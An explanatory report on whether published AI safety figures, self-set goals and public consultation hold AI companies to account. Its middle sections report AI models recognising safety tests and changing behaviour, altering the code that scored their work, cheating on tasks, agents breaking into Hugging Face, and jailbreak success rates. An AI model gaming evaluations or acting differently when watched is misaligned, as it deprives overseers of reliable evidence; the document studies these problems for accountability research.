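# Published safety metrics and public input as ways to hold AI companies to account

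## How could publishing numbers or asking the public hold an AI company to account?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish a lot about the safety of their own products. They usually release a new model (the trained system behind a product like ChatGPT) with a system card, which reports the developer's tests of the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Some companies also publish safety goals with target dates, or promise in writing to hold a model back if the required safeguards are not ready. A few have run consultations, which collect views from members of the public on how AI models should behave but leave the decision with the company.

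Supporters of these practices hope that a company will find it harder to cut corners once it has published its figures or asked people what they want. But cutting corners saves time and money, and the savings can be large for a company competing to release the best model. By comparison, adding a page to a system card takes almost no time or money. The useful test is therefore whether publicity or public input has ever led a company to change its conduct in a way that gave up revenue, time or competitive position.

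### What accountability requires

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", his term for whoever receives the account, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition, from his article on European Union institutions, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), is narrower than the common use of the word, which often just means openness.

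Bovens requires only that punishment be possible, not that it follow every time, because without that possibility the actor is merely handing over information. The forum can also leave the punishing to others. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Some consequences are informal, such as the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras.

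Disclosure supplies only the first part of accountability. A system card explains what the developer did, but it is addressed to the general public, no particular reader has a right to an answer, and the developer may face no consequences if readers dislike what they find. Bovens makes the same point about open government, which he regards as a precondition of accountability. He also distinguishes accountability from consultation, because consultation comes before a decision and accountability concerns what the actor has already done. A company can therefore ask the public how its model should behave without having to explain itself to them afterwards.

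### From a published figure to a changed decision

Published information can still lead to consequences, though less directly. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) examined how this happens in eight American disclosure systems, ranging from company accounts to food labels. An organisation releases new information. People who read and understand it change what they do, for example by buying elsewhere, selling shares or pressing for a stricter rule. The organisation notices their reaction, works out how it affects profits or reputation, and responds.

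Publishing information does not always change what people do. Fung and colleagues found that people use new information when it helps them get something they already want, reaches them when and where they make a decision, and is understandable. American employers have to keep data sheets on hazardous chemicals where their staff work, but the sheets did little to change workers' choices because many found them hard to follow and few had another job to go to. Hospital report cards failed for similar reasons. Patients kept relying on their doctors, friends and families, and a hospital stay is often an emergency that leaves no time to compare death rates.

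A disclosure rule for AI companies could have effects without being effective, a distinction Fung and colleagues draw because people may respond in ways that don't serve a rule's purpose. Dieters, for instance, used nutrition labels to lose weight, whereas Congress had wanted to reduce heart disease and cancer. Companies also sometimes act before anyone has reacted, so the absence of a visible outcry does not prove that disclosure did nothing. Chemical manufacturers promised drastic cuts in pollution nearly a year before the first public figures on their emissions came out.

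Several groups could act on what an AI company publishes. Customers can move to a rival if its model is about as good and they can tell which is safer. Staff can object, leak information or resign, which hurts the company most where skilled researchers are scarce. Investors can sell their shares or withhold money, though they may welcome a broken safety promise that brings in revenue. Journalists can't penalize a company themselves, but they can bring a breach to the attention of people who can. Regulators can fine a company or stop a release if a law gives them the power, and courts can award damages or enforce a duty once somebody brings a case. These groups want different things, so a company can satisfy one by disappointing another, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

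### Arnstein's ladder

An organisation can ask the public for its views and then ignore them. Sherry Arnstein described this problem in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), drawing on the American anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s. She had been the chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal scheme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods. Her ladder ranks participation on eight rungs by how much power people have over the result.

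| Rungs, from the bottom | Arnstein's grouping | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Non-participation | Lend their names, or receive instruction |
| Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism | Hear, speak and advise, while officials decide |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power | Bargain, hold a majority, or run the programme |

Consultation is the fourth rung, and Arnstein thought it a sham when officials offered nothing else. The people who write the questions partly determine the answers. At a meeting in New Haven, officials held a "vote" on their plan by asking for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, which hardly anyone would oppose. The influence was subtler in surveys. Mothers in poor districts kept telling researchers that they wanted small playgrounds, but most had no idea what else was possible. Arnstein suggests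 they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an option.

Her own evidence also shows consultation working. Planners in Denver knew that local storekeepers overcharged residents, and assumed the residents needed lessons in shopping. The residents explained that those storekeepers gave credit and cashed their cheques, so the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The planners had misunderstood the problem and had little reason to resist the change.

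Where officials did have something to lose, residents could not gain power through advice alone. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of those, angry demands from citizens forced the change. In Philadelphia, a community spokesman threatened a protest against the city's application for federal money. The city then accepted the residents' text on participation word for word, gave their organisation five of eleven seats on the policy committee, and agreed to send no plan to the city council until the two sides had settled their differences. Arnstein expected "big business" to face such demands next. She also took seriously the objections to giving citizens full control, including higher costs and lower efficiency. An AI company could raise the same objections.

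### When a promise is worth keeping

Both accounts turn on what a company stands to lose. Suppose that it has made a promise which has become expensive to honour. If it weighs only money, it keeps the promise when

(chance that someone notices a breach) × (chance that someone then reacts) × (loss if they do) > (gain from breaking the promise).

In an example with invented figures, a company has promised to hold back a model until a safeguard passes its tests, and waiting would cost $300 million in sales. Outsiders have a 40% chance of noticing an early release. If they notice, there is a 20% chance of a reaction strong enough to cost the company $1 billion. The expected loss from releasing early is 0.4 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $80 million, so the company releases the model early.

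If fuller publication made discovery certain, the expected loss would rise to $200 million, and the company would still break its promise. If discovery stayed at 40% but a regulator raised the chance of a reaction to 80%, the expected loss would be $320 million, and the company would wait. With these numbers, publicity alone is not enough, because too few of the people who learn of the breach can or will act.

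A company has some control over how much it can expect to lose by breaking a safety promise. If it promises only "appropriate" safeguards, outsiders cannot tell when it has broken the promise, which pushes its chance of being caught towards zero. Competitors affect how much it gains by breaking the promise, since an early release is worth more when a rival is about to launch. Managers may also keep an expensive promise because they believe in it, so a kept promise is weak evidence that outside pressure worked.

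The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to follow the public's advice. Philadelphia's officials conceded to residents who could endanger a federal grant. People who fill in a company's questionnaire rarely have comparable leverage over it.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Economists have measured the size of some of these terms in other industries. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within weeks the county passed a rule requiring restaurants to display their latest hygiene inspection result in the window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, lower scores earned a B or a C, and restaurants that scored below 70 had to display the score itself.

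In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, matching inspection scores to revenue from sales tax records. The county's cities adopted compulsory display of grade cards at different dates and inspectors came at random times, so the researchers could compare restaurants with and without a card in the same period. Compulsory cards raised scores by 4.40 points, or 5.3%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Afterwards, revenue rose 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and about 0.7% at B-grade ones, and fell 1% at C-grade ones. Jin and Leslie also reported a 20% drop in hospital admissions for food-borne illness.

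That last figure made the study famous, but later evidence casts doubt on it. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. They found that a huge salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one egg ranch, had struck Southern California a few years before the cards were introduced, and that illness was already falling across the region. In 1998 the reported salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues ran the original analysis on the other Southern California counties, as if those had introduced the cards, they found the same apparent effect.

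In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but conceded that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the policy may have affected nearby counties too, but that cannot explain a decline that began before the first card went up. The health benefit is unproven, but the evidence does not rule it out, because better-designed tests lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect, as Ho and colleagues noted in an earlier working paper.

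Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Their work still weakens the finding on scores, because Jin and Leslie had relied on the hospital figures to show that kitchens really were cleaner and that inspectors had not simply become more generous. The Transparency Policy Project, a Harvard research group that Fung helped to direct, reports later evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York. The strongest remaining finding is that customers rewarded restaurants for an A once they could see the grade.

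### The Toxics Release Inventory

A second American rule dealt with harm to people who were not customers. In 1986, after a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, Congress required manufacturers to report each year how many pounds of each toxic chemical every factory released. The public register of these reports is called the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported national releases fell by 43% between 1988 and 1999, according to Bui and Mayer's *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (2003).

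Investors reacted to the first figures, at least briefly, and the share prices of heavy polluters fell. Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information as Regulation* that the firms with the largest falls later cut their emissions. Residents, whom the law was meant to empower, did much less. Bui and Mayer found no apparent effect on house prices in Massachusetts, and Fung and colleagues report little lasting response from home buyers, workers or consumers. Legislators and federal regulators were the most eager users. They had wanted such data for years and used them to support stricter rules.

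The 43% also overstates what disclosure achieved, because other environmental rules were tightening in the same years. Some factories changed only their methods of estimating or reporting, and others switched to chemicals that were not necessarily less toxic. For these reasons, Fung and colleagues rated the system moderately effective.

### What made these rules work

Both rules were compulsory and used a common measure. In Los Angeles, an outside inspector gave the grade, customers saw it when choosing where to eat, and another restaurant was usually close by. Where and how scores appear matters a good deal. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp cut customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert cut it by a further 9%. The pollution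 register lacked the advantages of the restaurant grades and depended on officials who could act on the figures.

An AI company that publishes voluntarily usually chooses its own tests and reports them in a long technical document. Its customers have reason to care about reliability, but many of the dangers, such as help with making weapons, would fall on people who aren't its customers. Factory emissions are the closer parallel here, which suggests looking to regulators before customers to hold the company to account. Grades can also misdirect effort. Leslie warned in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health insurers given a report card might chase the best grade even if the criteria were wrong, and an AI developer could do the same with a published safety test.

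Four steps, from least to most demanding, make it possible to compare cases as different as a system card and a public vote.

| Step | What has happened | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Published | The company has released information or public views | A system card gives a safeguard's failure rate |
| Noticed | Outsiders have understood it and responded | A newspaper reports the rate and customers complain |
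| Cheap change | The company has altered something at little cost | It adds a test and rewrites a page |
| Costly change | The company has given up revenue, time or competitive position | It delays the release by two months |

A change can be costly without leaving the company worse off overall. A firm that delays a model for fear of losing customers still gives up the early sales. But the pressure must have caused the change. If a company postpones a launch because the product does not work yet, it loses time, but nobody has held it to account.

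## What safety figures do AI companies publish, and what do they measure?

AI companies publish two broad kinds of safety figures. Some come from tests: researchers give a model dangerous requests or opportunities to misbehave and count how often it responds badly. Others are counts from real use, such as the number of accounts a company has closed for fraud. Publishing either kind takes a company only to the lowest of the four steps. Outsiders can judge the company only if they know how it produced the number.

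### The main forms of disclosure

The system card is usually the fullest of these documents. The developer decides which tests to include and runs most of them itself. It normally publishes the card on the day it releases the model, although some cards have come out late or not at all. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, for example, was published with the model in 2026. It reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety policy. A model at that level can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The overview also lists the protections OpenAI added, such as stricter isolation of the model inside the company.

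Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months earlier. Companies disclose some unflattering findings. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its models were more open to misuse in certain tests where they operated a computer, and had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models as a whole.

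A system card describes a model at launch, but companies keep changing their models and safeguards afterwards. Partly for this reason, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025, a web page with scores for several models on the same tests. The tests measure how well models refuse forbidden requests, resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a safeguard), avoid factual errors, and obey the right instruction when two conflict. OpenAI chooses the tests, runs them and decides when to update the page, which covers only some of its safety testing.

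Anthropic's Transparency Hub, launched in February 2025, contains summaries of model tests and figures on how the service is run, including the number of banned accounts, appeals against bans and government requests for user data. These figures cover fixed periods and are not tied to model releases.

Reports on malicious use mostly describe individual cases. OpenAI has published them since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had described more than 40 networks it had caught breaking its rules, including scammers and covert propaganda operations. Its investigators choose which cases to write up. Readers learn how the abuse worked, but not what share of it OpenAI catches.

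OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that in a given week about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so those percentages amounted to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI worked with clinicians on the categories but did the measuring itself. It warned that the estimates could change considerably as its methods improved, because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

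| Form | Who chooses what to measure | Who measures it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Developer | Mostly the developer, sometimes with outside testers | Usually at release |
| Safety results page | Developer | Developer | When the developer updates it |
| Transparency hub | Company | Company | At intervals |
| Malicious-use report | Company's investigators | The same investigators | After they have acted on a case |
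| Users in distress | Company, with clinical advice | Company | When the company decides |

Figures from real use have an advantage over tests because they describe what people do with the product. But they depend heavily on how well the company detects abuse. If a company bans twice as many accounts as it did six months earlier, abuse may have doubled or the company may have become better at finding it, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

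### From a test to a published percentage

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes test results for 78 models on a public website, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its benchmarks (a fixed set of test tasks that researchers run on many models) measures how well safeguards hold when someone seeks help with chemical weapons. The result for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in a report dated 17 November 2026, is 1.4%, a figure whose origins are easier to trace than most.

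Gray Swan first holds a contest in which members of the public attack AI models whose names are hidden, and it pays those who succeed. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company has awarded more than $1 million in prizes and is offering another $300,000 in the relaunched contest. The contests give the company jailbreaks that have worked on real systems. Its researchers write the benchmark and run new models on it, using both single-message attacks and attacks that unfold over a conversation. They then calculate the chance that the safeguard breaks within one attempt and publish it in a report on the model.

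Developers do not choose these tests, so the tracker avoids one weakness of a system card. But it does have connections to the industry. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is relevant when OpenAI's models score well. Gray Swan publishes a policy on its independence.

The percentage also doesn't measure how useful the model's answer would have been. With a figure of 1.4%, a typical break could have produced a workable method or only a few facts from a textbook.

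### What 1.4% means over many attempts

Someone who wants help with a weapon will probably not give up after one refusal. If *p* is the chance of a break in one attempt, and every attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one break in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, *p* is 0.014. The safeguard holds in a single attempt with probability 0.986, and in all of 50 attempts with probability 0.986⁵⁰, or about 0.49. The chance that it breaks at least once is therefore about 51%. The same calculation for two other models on the tracker gives these results:

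| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 69% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 95% | 99.7% |

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. An attacker can learn from each refusal and try something better, which would push the true figure above 51%. But the true figure could also be lower, because an average may combine attacks or requests with very different success rates. Suppose that half of all requests break the safeguard 2.8% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1.4%, but the chance of success in 50 tries at a randomly chosen request falls to about 38%, because repeating a request from the second half never works. The figure would fall further if the company noticed the repeated attempts and closed the account.

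Gray Swan's own contests suggest that success is very uneven across participants. In one set of results, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8% per message. If every message had carried the same independent 2.8% chance, a participant who sent only 50 would have had about a 76% chance of at least one break. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, managed any, and they averaged about 133 each. Many of the others may have stopped after a few messages, but skill probably mattered too, and someone who has found one working attack can use it again. The 51% is therefore best read as an illustration of how quickly a small risk can grow.

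*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the strength of safeguards in dollars. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In tests under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. A dollar figure takes repeated attempts into account, and readers can compare it with what a criminal group might be able to afford.

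Both measures mean less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, because the developer cannot close an attacker's account or limit the number of attempts. Open-weight models also did worst in Gray Swan's tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026).

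### How uneven publication is

AI developers rarely publish safety results that let readers compare one model with another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, checked which of nine common "responsible AI" benchmarks, covering matters such as bias, factual accuracy and resistance to jailbreaks, the developers of seven leading models had reported. Of the 63 possible results, developers had reported five. Three of the five were for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 had none. For nine benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and coding, the same companies had reported 36 of 63 results.

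Companies with empty cells may still have run safety tests. Stanford HAI points out that developers run their own tests but seldom report them on a common scale. Some qualities are also hard to score uniformly, because a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may make no sense in a hospital. That explanation is weaker for jailbreaks, where a common test is easier to design.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. The review found that developers or others had used only 12 of them on the leading models by March 2024. In response, Kaiyom and colleagues ran five benchmarks on 24 models. Outside bodies have since done more of this testing. On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which Stanford HAI had named among evaluators that mostly ignored responsible AI, launched a safety index.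 According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with one of the company's own. It rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so that a model can't earn a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

Chinese companies publish even fewer safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found safety results it could match to a specific model for only 31 (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine models (1.1%) had such results by the time they launched. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

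These percentages need careful interpretation because the companies may have tested in private, and the count goes back to a period when system cards were uncommon anywhere. It also includes no comparable figure for American companies. Test results can also become public without Chinese developers publishing their own. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited companies to submit models for safety assessment in June and July 2026 and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. But participation was voluntary, so companies with the weakest safeguards could stay away.

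The timing of publication matters as much as the total. A customer or regulator who sees a result only after launch cannot use it to argue for delaying the launch, and by then the developer has less to gain from fixing a problem quietly. Some governments have begun to require publication, but most of the figures here came from companies that were not required to publish as much as they did.

### Why a published figure can mislead

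A developer that chooses its own tests can choose the ones it expects to pass. This can happen without dishonesty, because staff may test for the dangers they have already worked to prevent and miss others. Even a fair test can produce very different results under different conditions. On AILuminate, an industry safety benchmark, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but Stanford HAI reports that every model tested did worse when researchers used jailbreaks. If a company published only the ratings for ordinary use, its report would be accurate but would omit the results that matter most for misuse.

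To interpret a failure rate, readers also need to know the number of attempts, the version of the model, which safeguards were on, and what counted as a failure. Outside testers do not always report these details. Kaiyom and colleagues noted that the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, had published results for five models without naming them. They also complained that nobody else could check the tests that independent evaluators ran on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

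Missing detail is a bigger problem when a company uses a figure to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company still rated its newest model "High" for cyber risk, one level below "Critical". An expert quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) argued that if the break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. Outsiders could see the company's policy and its rating, but not how OpenAI had used the policy to reach the rating.

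A high score may also reflect memorisation, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include benchmark questions and answers. Models with internet access can look up answers during the test. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models doing this, and that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, saw models altering the code that scored their work.

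Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private to keep them out of training data. This makes its results harder to game but also harder to check, since outsiders cannot judge whether the questions are sensible. Publishing a few sample questions and retiring them from the test would give readers some idea of the content with little harm to the test.

Keeping a test secret does not stop a developer from training a model towards the kind of behaviour the test rewards. If engineers repeatedly adjust a model until it does well on honesty tests, its score would be the same whether it is honest in general or only in situations resembling the tests.

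### Models that recognise tests

Training towards a test does more damage if the model can tell when it is being tested. Researchers check for this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which sometimes includes remarks that the situation looks artificial. OpenAI found that such remarks became more common in o3, a 2025 model, and its successors as the company trained them to be more capable. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the American level within months. Neo Research, the lab behind that finding, named Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that could recognise tests, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

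The OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how often six models made the right decision in tests and in similar situations during real use. The models were working as agents on long tasks and had to decide what to do when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. This is the reverse of the obvious worry, that a model behaves well when it detects a test and badly otherwise, making the published figures look too good.

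Hsu and Arnesen think the gap arises from what a model believes the test is for. It was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. For instance, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work. In an experiment, telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose changed their success rates substantially, and telling them a wrong one changed the rates in the opposite direction.

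A smaller experiment on an Anthropic model fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a test's stated purpose makes the difference. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave, the rate fell to 7%. This line revealed both that the task was a test and that the test was about behaviour. It barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

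Fable 5.2 looked unusually honest on peralice's wider set of tests, cheating in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. It still cheated on a separate coding task, which was not designed as a trap but had exploitable flaws. A company that published only the 10% figure could mislead readers about how the model behaves when doing real work.

These studies suggest that when a model recognises a test, it can look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so readers cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the score. A company can do better by comparing test results with behaviour in real use, and OpenAI has started to track the difference. It also monitors models during training and internal use and has AI agents search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt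 their answers* (2026), a summary of reporting by the technology site The Decoder. Outsiders cannot repeat most of these checks, because only the company has the records of real use.

### Should the evidence come before the audit?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks auditing is a premature response to unreliable figures, at least for the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. An auditor needs a precise claim to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. Researchers also have not settled on methods for measuring the risk, so an audit could confirm that a company had followed its own procedure, but not whether the procedure was any good.

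Cotra therefore wants companies and third-party evaluators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could reach their own conclusions from what it had found. She gives three reasons for making the evidence public:

- Companies could learn from each other's safety work. Legal and social barriers make private exchanges between competitors difficult, so researchers already study rivals' system cards, which usually lack the detail they need.
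- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but gain much less than company staff from moving fast.
- Outsiders could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly one and few people will notice.

The last point bears directly on accountability, because a bare verdict gives Bovens's forum little to ask about.

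The security objection to publishing detailed evidence is that it can help attackers. A list of the jailbreaks that defeated a safeguard is useful both to the engineers repairing it and to anyone who wants to get past it. Software companies often fix a flaw before they publish it. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers should not assume this approach will work for them, because some harmful uses of AI have no quick fix. This is a good reason to withhold working attacks and instructions for weapons, but a much weaker one for withholding the number of attempts, the grading rules or the uncertainty in a result, which would give an attacker little help.

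Cotra's proposal is harder to reconcile with trade secrecy, because she wants companies to publish enough for rivals to copy their safety methods. A description of how a company trains or monitors its models may reveal how it builds them, and a company that has paid for a better method loses an advantage by publishing it. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to remove some commercially sensitive material. METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on methods but left out its prompts and code.

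An evaluator could instead see everything in confidence and publish only its conclusions. That would protect secrets but bring back the risk that the evaluator is too friendly to the company. As a compromise, the company could publish the methods and results and let several evaluators see the rest. The evaluators would then state what the company removed and whether it affected their conclusions, so readers would know which parts they had to take on trust.

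Publishing the evidence behind a percentage in a system card, unlike publishing the percentage alone, could give competitors something valuable. A company that published this evidence under outside pressure would therefore have made a sacrifice.

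## What happens when a company sets its own safety goals and grades itself?

Anthropic has put more of its safety plans in writing than most AI companies. Since February 2026 it has published dated safety goals, reports on whether it met them, and regular assessments of how dangerous its own models are. When it introduced these practices, it withdrew an older, stricter promise to stop developing or releasing models if the required safeguards were not ready.

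### The promise Anthropic made in 2023

The promise was part of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and matched each with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research institute GovAI.

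In 2023, a footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed an exception to its promise only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Many people still believed the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

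Anthropic also judged its own compliance. The policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026) lists several lapses from the first year. For example, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic said that rushing made the tests worse, which is plausible, but a company that writes its own rules can always extend a deadline it misses.

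The best evidence that the promise changed Anthropic's conduct comes from May 2025, when the company first released models with ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons) and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic credits the policy with getting this work done, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's later rewrite, has described how much effort it took. But this is the company's own account, and Anthropic might have built the protections anyway. That month, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

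### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and explains the withdrawal of the company's promise to pause as a response to competition. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened, which means it withdrew the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

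Anthropic's other reason was that the old policy had given it a motive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. That motive was relevant two weeks earlier, on 10 February, when Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

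Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic had addressed the subject in a voluntary public report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but it no longer promised the detailed case.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its rivals do. It moves stronger measures, such as security against theft by the most capable states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. But it decides for itself whether either condition holds, and it warns that it will often lack the information to be sure. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start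 from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them, and now starts from weaker ones that it raises if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

After readers pointed out unclear wording, Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Every company has that freedom, so outsiders cannot use this sentence to hold Anthropic to anything.

### How the Roadmap goals turned out

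The Frontier Safety Roadmap took over part of the old promise's role. Anthropic says it contains public goals on which the company will grade itself, "not hard commitments." It hopes that publishing target dates will push departments to cooperate on work that can conflict with commercial priorities. The complete version goes to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that can elect directors. The public version omits some details, so staff are better placed than the public to notice when a grade is too generous.

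By October 2026 Anthropic had closed seven goals, counting the two security research projects separately. The table draws on the update log that Anthropic keeps with the Roadmap and on *Previous goals*, its archive of old wording.

| Goal | First target date | Result Anthropic reported | Change to the goal | Could a reader check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April | Replaced by a goal for each project | No |
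| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March | Dropped in May without a follow-up goal | No, the report is internal |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July | None before completion | Yes |
| Study how the company could work under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | "Broadly achieved" | Date moved to 30 September | Only from Anthropic's description |
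| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", in full | "Provable inference" became "inference verification" | Only from Anthropic's description |
| Keep Claude's training in line with its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October | Deadline for publishing revisions tied to deployment | In part |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside participants | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 | None | In part |

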